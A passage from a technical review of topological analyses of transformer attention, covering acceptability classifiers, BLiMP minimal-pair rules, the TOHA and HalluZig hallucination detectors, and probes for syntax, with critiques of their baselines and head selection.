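| BERT, Swedish | .462 | .442 | test | .500 | .478 |
| XLM-R, Swedish | .243 | .255 | test | .297 | .322 |

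(The first pair of English scores is for in-domain sentences.) The features add .14 on average in the first comparison and only .01 in the second. Cherniavskii and colleagues emphasize gains of up to .14 for English, .24 for Italian and .08 for Swedish, all of which come from the first comparison.

A change of sources could explain the gap between development and test scores for English, but not for Italian, because Trotta and colleagues drew the Italian development and test sentences from the same sources in the same proportions. The features from XLM-R have an MCC of .683 on the Italian development set and .398 on the test set. Tuning a classifier on the development set would inflate its score there, but a gap this large is hard to explain by tuning alone.

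The English results show a similar sign. When Cherniavskii and colleagues reduced the features to 100 components and chose the settings by cross-validation within the training set, the in-domain score fell from .725 to .632, while the out-of-domain score barely changed, from .565 to .558. About two thirds of the in-domain gain disappeared, though this may be partly because the reduction discarded useful information.

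H0M alone is even less reliable. In the second comparison, it scored below the fine-tuned model in five of six cases. For Swedish BERT, it raised the MCC from .462 to .542 on the development set but lowered it from .500 to .375 on the test set. Cherniavskii and colleagues suggest that their features may miss errors of word choice and word formation, the only kinds in DaLAJ. One unacceptable sentence in DaLAJ uses *busiga*, Swedish for "mischievous", where the learner meant "busy". Such an error may have little effect on how the other words connect.

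Proskurina and colleagues reduced their features to at most 200 components and chose the number of components and the strength of the penalty on large coefficients to maximize the in-domain development score. Their in-domain scores are therefore optimistic. With fine-tuned models they obtained:

| Fine-tuned model | In-domain: model | Older features | New features added | Out-of-domain: model | Older features | New features added |
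| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English BERT | .634 | .649 | .726 | .561 | .548 | .556 |
| English RoBERTa | .692 | .680 | .695 | .637 | .620 | .604 |
| Russian BERT | .420 | .440 | .478 | .438 | .447 | .440 |
| Russian RoBERTa | .530 | .581 | .594 | .530 | .584 | .558 |

These are all development scores. In fine-tuned models, adding chordality and the matching number improves every in-domain score but lowers three of the four out-of-domain scores. In frozen models, the two features improve every out-of-domain score, by .012 to .034, so they do seem to capture something useful. The paper emphasizes directed attention graphs, but its results don't show what direction adds, because both feature sets include the directed counts.

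The test results are also mixed. On the out-of-domain half of CoLA's hidden test, the extended features from English BERT scored .469, while the fine-tuned model itself scored .509. For RoBERTa, the features scored .616 and the model .608. On the Russian test sentences, no difference was larger than .02. Including the results for Betti numbers on CoLA and for the Italian and Swedish test sets, there are 11 comparisons on test sentences between a fine-tuned acceptability model and the largest set of features computed from it. The features scored higher in five, lower in five and tied in one, and the average difference is close to zero.

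The largest of the five wins, .042 for Italian BERT, also depends on a weak baseline. Cherniavskii and colleagues report .382 for their fine-tuned model and .424 for the features. On the same 975 test sentences, Trotta and colleagues got .603 from an Italian BERT of the same size, averaged over ten training runs with a standard deviation of .022. They trained for 12 epochs, three times as long. The features thus improved on a weak model but still scored well below a better-trained one. For XLM-R, the two groups' baselines were close (.434 and .440), and the features lowered the score.

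The Swedish BERT baseline also looks reasonable. Its accuracy was 74.2%, close to the 73% that Klezl, Ali Mohammed and Volodina (2022) reported in *Exploring Linguistic Acceptability in Swedish Learners’ Language* for a network that used BERT's vectors, on one of their three DaLAJ test sets. The topological features scored below this baseline as well.

Even a consistent gain wouldn't rule out that the features recover BERT's decision. BERT's output layer uses only the classification token's vector from the last layer, while the logistic regression uses numbers from every head in every layer. If many heads contain noisy traces of the decision, combining them could give a better answer than the output layer, just as averaging several models often beats the best of them.

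Proskurina and colleagues also gave the rarer class more weight in the logistic regression and adjusted its cut-off for calling a sentence unacceptable. Averaged over the two English development sets, fine-tuned BERT caught 55.6% of syntactic errors, while the logistic regression on topological features caught 73.0%. But the share of acceptable sentences recognised fell from 94.3% to 84.5%. Lowering the cut-off for "unacceptable" has this effect even when the features add no new information. A fairer comparison would train the same logistic regression, with the same tuning, on BERT's vectors from every layer.

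Features from frozen models can't reflect a decision learned from the labels, but they don't show that BERT uses what the classifier finds. In "Maryann should leaving", the last word is unexpected, which changes its vector and can change the attention in many heads. The barcodes may reflect this change whether or not any later computation depends on it. Logistic regression also uses anything that correlates with the labels, and Cherniavskii and colleagues found that the number of tokens influenced their classifier. A higher benchmark score wouldn't show that BERT uses these features, because the benchmark only compares labels with attention that BERT has already computed.

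## Scores from selected attention heads

A simpler method than training a classifier on features from every head is to compute one topological number per head, then compare it between two sentences or average it over a few heads. The results are easier to interpret, because a classifier that combines every head can succeed without revealing which heads matter. But researchers have to choose the heads, and they have usually needed labelled examples to do so.

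### Two rules for minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two sentences that differ slightly, only one of which is acceptable. "Cheryl had trained Tara" is acceptable, but "Cheryl had murmured Tara" isn't, because nobody can murmur a person. *BLiMP* (2019) introduced a benchmark with 67 types of pair, which cover 12 phenomena such as agreement and ellipsis. Each type has 1,000 pairs built from templates. The task is to pick the acceptable sentence in each pair, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

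The usual method for BERT-like models comes from *Masked Language Model Scoring* (Salazar, Liang and colleagues, 2019). It hides each token in turn, takes the log of the probability that the model gives to the hidden token, and adds up the results. It counts the sentence with the higher total as acceptable, and it requires no labelled pairs.

Cherniavskii and colleagues instead used the attention graphs of frozen BERT and RoBERTa, both with 144 heads. Their simpler rule is to choose the sentence with the lower H0M. Each sentence about Cheryl has seven tokens, including the full stop and the two special tokens, so H0M is the mean of six bars. Suppose that in some head the links of the spanning tree have an average weight of .55 with "trained" and .50 with "murmured". H0M is then .45 for "trained" and .50 for "murmured", so the rule selects the sentence with "trained". This assumes that the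 tokens of an acceptable sentence are more strongly linked.

The other rule uses Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which compares the two graphs directly. For sentences a and b it works as follows:

1. Match the tokens by position, so that "trained" and "murmured" share a vertex.
2. Raise the distance threshold from 0. At each threshold, take b's graph and a shared graph, which contains only the links that both sentences have by then.
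3. When a link in b's graph joins two components that are still separate in the shared graph, a feature is born. It dies when the shared graph joins them too.
4. Add up the lifetimes to get RTD(a, b).

In Cherniavskii and colleagues' example, "murmured" links at distance .47 to a group of "Tara", the full stop and the special tokens. The same link appears in the "trained" sentence only at .65, so the feature lasts .18. The rule picks sentence a if RTD(a, b) is less than RTD(b, a). If a is the "trained" sentence, this feature adds to RTD(a, b) and so favours the wrong sentence. The rule gets the pair right only if the features in RTD(b, a) add up to more than those in RTD(a, b).

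RTD looks more sophisticated than H0M, but the two rules are nearly the same. The number of features alive at any threshold is the number of components in the shared graph minus the number in b's graph. Summing over all thresholds turns both counts into tree lengths:

RTD(a, b) = H0S(shared) − H0S(b) + loops

The last term is there because the software computes RTD from an H1 barcode, which also picks up loops that b's graph has and the shared graph lacks. H0S(shared) is the same in both directions, so it cancels when the rule compares them. Apart from loops, the RTD rule therefore picks the sentence with the lower H0S. If both sentences have the same number of tokens, as in most BLiMP pairs, that is also the one with the lower H0M. (If they differ, Cherniavskii and colleagues cut the longer one for RTD, which may remove the very token that matters.)

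The chain and star from earlier, which have the same H0 barcode, illustrate this. Both have an H0S of 1.5, and their shared graph has a tree of length 1.8. RTD is 0.3 from the chain to the star and 0.4 from the star to the chain. The difference of 0.1 is the length of the chain's only loop.

The results fit this account. BERT's best single head gets 75.4% with either rule, and its two scores differ by at most 0.2 points on each of the 12 phenomena. Cherniavskii and colleagues also searched for the best head for each phenomenon, and both rules led to the same head in 19 of 24 cases. A good score for RTD is therefore little evidence for anything beyond the strength of the spanning tree. RTD also takes much longer to compute.

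### Results on BLiMP

These are the overall accuracies in per cent:

| Method | Labelled pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Masked-model scoring | none | 84.2 | 85.4 |
| H0M, vote of all 144 heads | none | 64.8 | 74.3 |
| RTD, vote of all 144 heads | none | 65.3 | 74.3 |
| H0M, one head for all pairs | to choose the head | 75.4 | 81.9 |
| RTD, one head for all pairs | to choose the head | 75.4 | 80.8 |
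| H0M, one head per phenomenon | to choose the heads | 81.7 | 86.5 |
| RTD, one head per phenomenon | to choose the heads | 81.8 | 86.8 |
| H0M, selected ensemble | to choose the heads | 84.3 | 87.8 |
| RTD, selected ensemble | to choose the heads | 85.8 | 88.9 |

An ensemble is a group of 9 to 59 heads that decides by majority vote. The best one scores 88.9%, which Cherniavskii and colleagues describe as human-level performance. This is slightly above the human baseline of 88.6%, the rate at which individual raters agreed with the labels. According to *BLiMP-RO* (2026), a Romanian counterpart of the benchmark, the majority of raters agreed with the labels on 96.4% of the pairs tested. The 96.4% figure is arguably the fairer comparison because the ensemble also votes.

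The comparison with masked-model scoring is more important, but it is uneven because Cherniavskii and colleagues used labelled pairs to choose heads. They generated up to 100 pairs for each of the 67 types, or as many as 6,700 in total. They tested every head individually. To build ensembles, they started from single heads, repeatedly added two more, and kept the 40 best groups at each step. They also chose between two scoring rules for each head. The paper doesn't define these rules, but they are probably the rule above and its reverse. If so, for some of the selected heads, a weaker tree may count as the sign of an acceptable sentence.

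None of the labelled pairs used to select the heads appear in BLiMP, so the heads were not simply fitted to the test. But masked-model scoring used no labelled pairs. With RoBERTa, the topological rules score 74.3% without labels, 11 points below masked-model scoring, and 88.9% with labels, 3.5 points above it. The whole lead therefore depends on labels that masked-model scoring didn't have. A fair test would give both methods the same pairs, for example by training a small classifier on RoBERTa's vectors.

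The labelled pairs also resemble the test pairs unusually closely, because they come from BLiMP's own generator. If the acceptable sentences of some type usually contain one word and the unacceptable ones another, a head that happens to link the first word more strongly would be selected and do well on the test without any sensitivity to grammar. RoBERTa's gain over masked-model scoring comes mostly from three phenomena. The RTD ensemble is ahead by 14.4 points on quantifiers, 13.2 on words such as "ever" that need a negative context, and 9.1 on pronoun binding. Of the other nine phenomena, it is behind on seven and ahead by at most 2.3 points on the rest.

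Cherniavskii and colleagues also report the highest accuracy from five runs. If accuracy across runs follows a bell curve, the best of five averages about 1.2 standard deviations above the mean. They don't give the spread, so the 0.3-point lead over the human baseline could come entirely from reporting the best run.

They acknowledge the main problem in a footnote, writing that the setup "may contradict the original task formulation", which is unsupervised. They defend it by saying that they use the extra pairs to find the heads that contribute most and to study their linguistic roles, without changing the model's weights. This is reasonable for a study of heads, but it doesn't make the accuracies comparable.

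Head selection needs few labels for some phenomena. With a single labelled pair per phenomenon, RoBERTa ensembles averaged 90% on the agreement of words such as "himself" and 87% on the agreement of determiners and nouns. The amount of data matters more for quantifiers, where accuracy varied by about ten points. The models were frozen, so the labels can't have shaped their attention. The results are therefore good evidence that some heads in a pre-trained model form stronger trees on one side of many grammatical contrasts.

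The baseline isn't settled either. In *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, Kauf and Ivanova (2023) found that the original method inflates the scores of words that the model splits into several tokens, because the visible tokens make the hidden one easy to predict. They correct this by also hiding the tokens that follow it in the same word, and report that the choice of method affects results on BLiMP.

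### How TOHA scores an answer

Language models often answer questions from documents that a search system has put in the prompt. An answer is unsupported if it contains something that the documents don't. Bazarova and colleagues built TOHA, a detector of unsupported answers, on the idea that these answers have weaker links to the prompt in certain attention heads.

The calculation divides the tokens into prompt and answer. Distances are again 1 minus the attention weight, except that all distances within the prompt are set to zero, so the prompt behaves like a single point. The H0 bars of non-zero length correspond to the links of a spanning forest that connects every answer token to the prompt, either directly or through other answer tokens. Their total length is MTop-Div. Bazarova and colleagues divide it by the number of answer tokens to get a score between 0 and 1.

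Suppose an answer has three tokens, X, Y and Z. X puts .7 of its attention on one prompt token. Y puts .6 on X and .2 on the prompt. Z puts .5 on itself, .3 on one prompt token and .1 on each of X and Y. The forest consists of the links from X to the prompt (.3), Y to X (.4) and Z to the prompt (.7). MTop-Div is their sum, 1.4, or .47 per token. If Z put .9 on a single prompt token instead, the per-token score would fall to .27.

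In this example, each link in the forest is some answer token's strongest link to an earlier token. In a decoder, such links always attach the whole answer to the prompt, because every one of them points backwards. The forest is the shortest way of doing this, so

MTop-Div / |R| ≤ 1 − m̄

where |R| is the number of answer tokens and m̄ is the average, over those tokens, of the largest weight each puts on an earlier token. The forest can be shorter than this only if it uses two backward links from the same token. For a one-token answer, the score is exactly 1 minus that token's largest weight on the prompt. MTop-Div may therefore often be close to an average of maximum weights.

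TOHA chooses heads using 100 labelled answers. For each head, it computes the average score of the unsupported answers minus the average score of the supported ones, and ranks the heads by this difference. It then tries the top head, the top two and so on up to ten, and keeps the number of heads that gives the best ROC AUC on the labelled answers. The score of a new answer is its average score over the chosen heads.

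### TOHA's results

The ROC AUCs on new answers, averaged over five splits of the data, were:

| Model | MS MARCO | CNN/DM | CoQA | SQuAD | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B | .76 | .60 | .89 | .96 | .66 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | .65 | .56 | .90 | .87 | .68 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | .67 | .56 | .92 | .88 | .66 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | – | – | .84 | .87 | .65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | – | – | .79 | .77 | .69 |

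MS MARCO contains questions with long answers, CoQA and SQuAD mostly have short ones, and CNN/DM and XSum are sets of news summaries. TOHA had or tied for the highest score against eight other detectors in 15 of these 21 cases. One of them, SelfCheckGPT, generates further answers to the same prompt and checks whether they agree. It generated one extra answer in the main comparison. With 20, it beat TOHA in seven cases and tied in one, but required much more computation.

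The scores on summaries are poor, which Bazarova and colleagues attribute to made-up tokens being only a small part of a long response. The score is an average, so if ten tokens out of 200 are made up, it can rise by at most .05, even if their links go from length 0 to length 1.

The labels may partly explain the high scores on CoQA and SQuAD. For these datasets, Bazarova and colleagues labelled an answer as supported if it matched a reference answer exactly. If an answer had little overlap with the reference answers and contained none of them, they asked GPT-4o to confirm that it was a hallucination. They left out the answers in between, so the two classes are further apart than they would be in practice. SQuAD's reference answers are also copied word for word from the passage, so a head that tracks copying could separate them from other answers without detecting whether a claim is true.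 None of the eight other detectors uses answer length alone, which would be a useful check because length does well on some benchmarks.

The head-selection problem applies here too, since most of the other detectors need no labelled answers. Bazarova and colleagues address it better than the BLiMP experiments did, by training a linear probe for LLaMA-2-13B on 100 labelled answers, the same number TOHA uses. TOHA scored .92 against the probe's .65 on CoQA, .88 against .78 on SQuAD, and .01 to .08 higher on the other three datasets. With so few labels, using them to choose heads seems to work better than using them to fit a probe.

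Several ablations show which parts of the method matter:

- *Number of heads.* A single head already gives strong results.
- *Number of labels.* Performance with 50 labelled answers is not much worse than with more.
- *Links within the prompt.* Bazarova and colleagues replaced MTop-Div with the length of the spanning tree of the whole graph, for Mistral-7B and LLaMA-2-7B. The ROC AUC fell from about .9 to .60 and .75 on CoQA, and on MS MARCO it fell below .4, which is worse than guessing.
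- *Choice of score.* When they ranked heads by entropy or two other scores, the best heads on MS MARCO did not separate the classes on CoQA.

The third result shows that the links from the answer to the prompt carry the signal. It doesn't show that their topology matters, because a simple average of the answer tokens' strongest links would also leave out the links within the prompt.

### Heads that recur, and copying

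The same four attention heads in Mistral-7B and the same three in LLaMA-2-7B best separated unsupported answers from supported ones in each of three datasets. Bazarova and colleagues call these heads "hallucination-aware".

Chance is an unlikely explanation, because the heads that scored well by chance would differ from one dataset to the next. Within a single dataset, chance can produce high scores. With 50 answers of each kind, a head with random outputs has an expected ROC AUC of .5 with a standard error of about .06, and the best of 1,024 such heads would reach about .69. A head's score on the answers used to choose it therefore means little.

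Bazarova and colleagues also used heads chosen on one dataset to score answers from another. For Mistral-7B, this made no statistically significant difference on the two summary datasets. This is weak evidence that the heads transfer, because heads chosen on those same datasets reached only .60 and .66, and five runs per condition are too few to detect small losses. Bazarova and colleagues describe the transferred scores as competitive on the question-answering datasets.

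Bazarova and colleagues propose that some of the heads TOHA selects are copying heads. A copying head attends to the text that followed an earlier occurrence of the current text, which helps the model repeat it. If it finds no earlier occurrence, it attends to the first token. They ranked all the heads in each model by how strongly they copy, and the heads that TOHA selected most often were frequently among the top 25. This suggests that copying heads find a match when an answer repeats its source, and attend to the first token when the model makes something up.

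However, the fallback alone can't explain a higher MTop-Div. The first token belongs to the prompt, so strong attention to it counts as a short link and lowers the score. Unsupported answers score higher only if attention to the first token is weaker than attention to a real match, or is spread over more tokens. Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, also expect sinks to often be part of the forest, so it matters how much of the score comes from the sink.

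Copying can be measured without any labelled answers, so Bazarova and colleagues also tested a version of TOHA that simply averages the four strongest copying heads:

| Model | Dataset | Heads chosen with labels | Four copying heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-2-7B | CoQA | .90 | .89 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | MS MARCO | .65 | .62 |
| Mistral-7B | CoQA | .89 | .77 |
| Mistral-7B | MS MARCO | .76 | .66 |

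For LLaMA-2-7B, copying accounts for nearly all of TOHA's performance. For Mistral-7B, using labelled answers selects better heads, so copying explains at most part of the performance. The idea of using copying heads came from inspecting heads chosen with labels, but this approach is still the best solution to the head-selection problem so far.

If the copying account is right, TOHA detects whether an answer repeats its source, not whether the source supports it. It could then flag a correct paraphrase and miss a false sentence assembled from the source's phrases. Testing it on both kinds of sentence would show whether it detects repetition or support.

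### HalluZig

HalluZig, by Samaga and colleagues, takes nearly the opposite approach. It averages all the heads in a layer and trains a random forest on loops tracked across layers. If the signal is in a few heads, as TOHA's results suggest, this averaging should weaken it.

Their main tables give the best of several runs, and an appendix gives the mean of five. The ROC AUCs for persistence images, which did best overall, were:

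| Dataset | Model | Best run | Mean of five runs | Best attention baseline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FAVA | Llama-2-7b | .821 | .787 | .723 |
| FAVA | Llama-3-8b | .826 | .789 | .682 |
| FAVA | Vicuna-7b | .833 | .792 | .717 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.1-8b | .733 | .659 | .589 |
| TruthfulQA | Llama-3.2-3b | .641 | .621 | .581 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.1-8b | .730 | .683 | .748 |
| NQ-Open | Llama-3.2-3b | .712 | .673 | .694 |

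Humans labelled the passages in FAVA, while GPT-4o-mini labelled the answers to the TruthfulQA and NQ-Open questions. On FAVA and TruthfulQA, HalluZig beats the baselines even when its scores are averaged across runs. On NQ-Open with Llama-3.2-3b, its best run beats the baselines, but its average is below them. Results vary widely between runs, partly because the test sets are small. In TruthfulQA, 711 of the 817 answers received the same label and 91 received the next most common one, so a test set of one fifth of the answers contains only about 18 with the second label.

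HalluZig's best runs had ROC AUCs of .73 to .74 on summaries from RAGTruth, which also supplied TOHA's MS MARCO and CNN/DM data. TOHA scored .56 to .60 on its CNN/DM summaries. The test sets and labelled data differ, so the two can't be ranked, but a classifier trained on many examples may work better on long texts than an average over tokens.

Text length could explain part of HalluZig's success. HalluZig keeps the top 10% of the weights, so the number of links grows with the square of the number of tokens, and the number of loops grows almost as fast. A random forest could therefore use the number of loops as a proxy for length. Samaga and colleagues don't report a comparison between texts of equal length.

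Following loops across layers worked better than describing each layer separately, which lowered the F1 by about 13 points. A classifier trained on features from Vicuna-7b also worked on features from Llama-3-8b, and vice versa, beating the baseline by a few points each time. The researchers conclude that different models may show similar patterns when they hallucinate. But both models read passages from the same collection, so the transfer could also come from properties of the text, including its length.

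They also found that the first 70% of the layers give over 98% of the F1 from all layers on FAVA, and suggest that hallucination arises well before the last layer. But F1 had little room to fall. The reported rates imply that about 56 of 92 test passages contained hallucinations, so calling every passage hallucinated would already give an F1 of .76, compared with .80 to .82 for HalluZig's best runs.

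### What stable heads leave open

A head that separates two classes on several datasets gives researchers a specific part of the model to study, which a classifier with thousands of features doesn't. But the head might not be responding to the error itself. Voronkova, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) give an example in *CodeTD*, where they applied a divergence like MTop-Div to code written by language models and trained a classifier to predict whether the code would pass its tests. They also listed the 15 single-head features that worked best across several programming languages, three for each of five models.

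Ten of the 15 features measure the average attention from tokens to themselves, which isn't a topological property. In nine of those ten, the tokens belong to the prompt. A decoder's prompt tokens can't attend to the answer that follows, so these nine features have the same value for every solution to a given problem, right or wrong. They can only reflect how hard the problem is for the model. One of them, in StarCoder2-7B, has a ROC AUC of .71 to .78 in all five languages on versions of the HumanEval benchmark, but .58 on a different set of problems (MBPP). The scores may be similar across languages because the problems are largely the same.

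Stable heads are also specific to a model. In *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs*, Jalilifard, Rocha and colleagues (2026) compared attention during correct and made-up answers in four models. In most heads of Phi-4 and Qwen3-32B, tokens attended to themselves more in made-up answers than in correct ones. The pattern was reversed, though less clearly, in most heads of LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. So we can't assume that a head found in one model has a counterpart in another. Further training of the same model may change the useful heads less than switching models does. Two of the three best features for Magicoder come from the same heads as in DeepSeek-Coder, the model it was built from.

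A second training run of the same model might not produce the same heads. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) criticises research on single heads for rarely establishing that they are representative, and proposes comparing attention matrices across runs with different random seeds. The heads that TOHA selects have not been tested this way, so their stability across datasets has so far been shown only within individual trained models.

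## Probing for syntax

A head that separates acceptable from unacceptable sentences might be responding to their syntax, vocabulary or length. Probing tests for such properties one at a time by training a small classifier, called a probe, to predict each property from the features.

### Length, tree depth and meaning

Kushnareva and colleagues probed their features with SentEval, a set of ten tasks. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector* (2018), Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues built these tasks from book sentences of 5 to 28 words. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of three baselines: always choosing the most common answer, a classifier given only the sentence's length, and a classifier given only its individual words. The last column gives an estimate of the best achievable accuracy.

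| Group | The probe must predict | Most common answer | Length only | Words only | Upper bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Surface | length, in six ranges | 20.0 | 100 | 22.7 | 100 |
| Surface | which of 1,000 words occurs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 97.8 | 100 |
| Syntactic | depth of the syntax tree | 17.9 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 84.0 |
| Syntactic | sequence of top-level phrases | 5.0 | 9.3 | 41.9 | 84.0 |
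| Syntactic | whether two neighbouring words are in the wrong order | 50.0 | 50.6 | 49.5 | 98.0 |
| Semantic | tense of the main verb | 50.0 | 56.5 | 77.7 | 85.0 |
| Semantic | whether the subject is plural | 50.0 | 50.3 | 68.9 | 88.0 |
| Semantic | whether the object is plural | 50.0 | 50.1 | 64.0 | 86.5 |
| Semantic | whether one noun or verb is out of place | 50.0 | 50.2 | 38.0 | 81.2 |
| Semantic | whether two clauses are in the wrong order | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.5 | 85.0 |

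Longer sentences usually have deeper syntax trees, so Conneau and colleagues chose sentences in which depth and length are nearly unrelated. Predicting depth from length therefore beats always guessing the most common depth by only 0.2 points.

For every head of a frozen BERT, Kushnareva and colleagues trained two logistic regressions per task, one on the head's output and the other on threshold counts and barcode summaries from its attention graph. They show the results for sentence length and tree depth as heat maps, without accuracies. Most heads' outputs contain information about length, especially in layers 1 to 8, but the graph features capture it mainly in layer 1 and in fewer heads elsewhere. Tree depth is easiest to predict in layers 1 to 5 from the outputs, and in layers 5 to 9 from the barcode summaries. On most semantic tasks, the regressions are much less accurate with the graph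 features than with the outputs. Kushnareva and colleagues conclude that the features carry surface and structural information but no semantics.

A text of n tokens has n − 1 finite H0 bars, so the result for length doesn't need a linguistic explanation. It's odd that only some heads reveal the length. Perhaps the probes for length used only the threshold counts, or padding gave all the graphs the same number of tokens.

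Tree depth is a better test of syntax. But the H0 bars don't record the shape of a tree, so if barcode summaries predict depth, they must do so mainly through the strength of the links. Link strength may differ between sentences with many subordinate clauses and sentences with few. Individual words also give some information about depth, as the 24.1% in the table shows. Kushnareva and colleagues report neither a length-only probe on their reduced dataset nor a probe of an untrained BERT, so it isn't clear how much of the accuracy comes from syntax that BERT has learned.

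The drop on semantic tasks is also hard to interpret. Conneau and colleagues call the boundary between their syntactic and semantic tasks somewhat arbitrary. A head's output is a weighted sum of value vectors, which contain information about the words themselves. The attention matrix doesn't include these vectors, so topological features computed from it miss some of that information. Three of the five semantic tasks concern tense and number, and a classifier that uses only the words gets 64% to 78% on them. In 95.2% of the test sentences for tense, the main verb has the most common tense in the sentence. The drop may therefore only mean that the features don't identify the words in a sentence. A good check would be the task of finding which of 1,000 words occurs in a sentence, which counts as a surface task but should be nearly impossible from a barcode, but Kushnareva and colleagues don't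 report it separately.

### Constructions and errors

Cherniavskii and colleagues used a grammatically annotated version of the CoLA development set to examine which constructions their acceptability classifiers handle well. With features from fine-tuned models, the MCC was high on simple sentences and on sentences whose verbs have prepositional arguments or an unusual argument structure. It was moderate on questions, on optional phrases such as adverbials, and on sentences with comparatives or words like "ever".

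These scores don't show that the features represent the constructions. A sentence that contains a question can be unacceptable because of a wrong verb form, and the classifier's rejection counts as correct whatever caused it.

To find out which features the classifier relied on, Cherniavskii and colleagues reduced those from fine-tuned BERT to 100 principal components and computed Shapley values. The Shapley value of a component is its average effect on the classifier's output when components are added one at a time, taken over every possible order. The six most important components were:

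| Component | Main content | Mean absolute Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | numbers of links and connected components, last layer | 3.18 |
| 7 | number of cycles, same heads | .60 |
| 9 | distances to all ideal patterns except commas, lower and middle layers | .44 |
| 24 | threshold counts, first and last layers | .30 |
| 12 | distances to the classification-token and next-token patterns | .28 |
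| 0 | number of tokens | .27 |

Component 1 captures the most variation, so sentence length accounts for more of the variation in the features than anything else does. A classifier that uses only these six components has an MCC of .615 in-domain and .541 out-of-domain, close to its scores with all 100. Component 1 alone does almost as well in-domain but clearly worse out-of-domain, so the other five matter mainly for sentences from new sources. Length may help by correcting the other counts, since a longer sentence tends to have more links and connected components whether or not it is acceptable. This would fit AlMarri's finding that length is useless as the only feature.

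The descriptions of these components include no barcode summaries, except possibly the number of bars in component 0. The components that matter for particular constructions are mostly distances to ideal patterns, which are the least topological features in the set. For example, component 12 is important for sentences with prepositional arguments and for clauses that leave out "that", as in "I know he left". Component 15, which measures attention to the first token, is important for passives.

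If the features captured syntax but not meaning, they should help most with syntactic errors. Proskurina and colleagues give the percentage of unacceptable sentences caught by fine-tuned BERT and by a classifier trained on its graph features, averaged over two development sets:

| Type of error | English BERT | English features | Russian BERT | Russian features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax | 55.6 | 73.0 | 55.7 | 76.6 |
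| Semantics | 63.0 | 76.3 | 25.0 | 46.6 |
| Word forms | 69.4 | 82.5 | 20.0 | 53.9 |
| "Hallucination" | 68.5 | 78.8 | 53.9 | 73.9 |

The last category covers extra or missing words in English and errors by text-generating models in Russian. The features add 17 points for syntax and 13 for semantics in English, and 21 and 22 in Russian. These gains don't show a clear division between syntax and meaning, and part of each comes from the classifier's adjusted cut-off. The categories are also loose, since the English "syntax" group contains every error that didn't fit the other three.

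Proskurina and colleagues also report that, in both languages, attention in acceptable sentences tends to concentrate on a single token, usually the main verb, while in unacceptable ones it is spread more evenly. This agrees with the finding on minimal pairs that acceptable sentences tend to have stronger trees in selected heads. It would be useful to know how often the central token is the verb, because in many BERT heads it is the separator.

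### Heads with similar barcodes

Perez and Reinauer looked for groups among the barcodes without using linguistic labels. For one sentence at a time, they computed the barcodes of all 144 heads in a fine-tuned BERT and the 1-Wasserstein distance between each pair. This distance is the smallest total shift of births and deaths that turns one barcode into the other, where a bar without a partner shrinks to length zero. They then used UMAP to place the heads on a plane, keeping heads with similar barcodes close together. They coloured each head by the type of its attention map, which they judged by eye: diagonal (attention to neighbouring tokens), vertical (attention to a few central tokens), a combination of the two, or mixed.

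The head types did not form groups. This is unsurprising for H0, because a chain and a star can have the same bars. But the pictures from the version with filled triangles showed no clear grouping either. In some pictures, the vertical and mixed heads tended to lie apart, but with no clean boundary between them.

The same heads nevertheless clustered together from sentence to sentence. In the H0 pictures, 20 of the 23 heads in a cluster for one sentence also appeared in a cluster of 30 for another. Two random groups of these sizes would share about five. Perez and Reinauer take this as evidence that heads specialise in searching for specific information.

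The clusters are too stable to be due to chance, but they could have a simpler cause. If some heads have strong links on every sentence and others have weak ones, they would cluster by link strength regardless of what they detect. For example, a head that attends to the separator by default would have short bars on almost any sentence. Perez and Reinauer looked for a common pattern in the barcodes of the H0 cluster and didn't find one.

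### Is the spanning tree a parse?

A dependency parse links every word except one, the root, to the word it depends on. A parse of n words therefore has n − 1 links and no loops, like the spanning tree behind the H0 bars. This suggests that the two trees might be similar, and Kushnareva and colleagues cite an earlier comparison as showing that attention graphs can capture dependencies.

*Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?* (Htut, Phang and colleagues, 2019) made that comparison and reached a more negative conclusion. Htut and colleagues used the large version of BERT, which has 384 heads. They removed the special tokens, merged word fragments into words and found the spanning tree with the greatest total weight in each head. They then counted how many links of the correct parse the tree contained, ignoring direction. The best trees were much closer to the parses than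 trees from a BERT with random weights, but only slightly closer than a right-branching tree, which links each word to the next one. The BERT trees also had an advantage over that baseline, because Htut and colleagues supplied the correct root.

Without edge directions, a right-branching tree is a chain that links each word to the next. BERT's previous-token and next-token heads produce nearly the same chain, so they can match the right-branching baseline without tracking syntax.

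To test individual relations, Clark and colleagues, and later Htut and colleagues, took the word that receives the most attention from each word as the attention head's prediction. The table gives the accuracy of the best head for each relation, in per cent. The fixed-distance baseline always picks the word at the most successful or most common distance, such as one word to the right.

| Relation | Htut: best head | Htut: fixed distance | Htut: random BERT | Clark: best head | Clark: fixed distance |
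| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | 60.7 | 40.4 | 16.8 | 58.5 | 45.5 |
| Direct object | 86.4 | 40.5 | 12.9 | 86.8 | 40.0 |
| Determiner | 96.3 | 56.7 | 12.6 | 94.3 | 51.7 |
| Adjective | 84.0 | 78.7 | 11.1 | 75.6 | 68.3 |
| Adverb | 62.6 | 57.6 | 11.8 | 48.8 | 40.2 |

Some heads specialise in objects or determiners, but no head does well on all relations. In Clark and colleagues' experiments, the best single head found the correct parent for 34.5% of words, compared with 26.3% for a right-branching baseline.

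Clark and colleagues got much further by combining heads. Their probe estimates the probability that word i is the parent of word j as

p(i|j) ∝ exp(Σₖ wₖαᵏᵢⱼ + uₖαᵏⱼᵢ)

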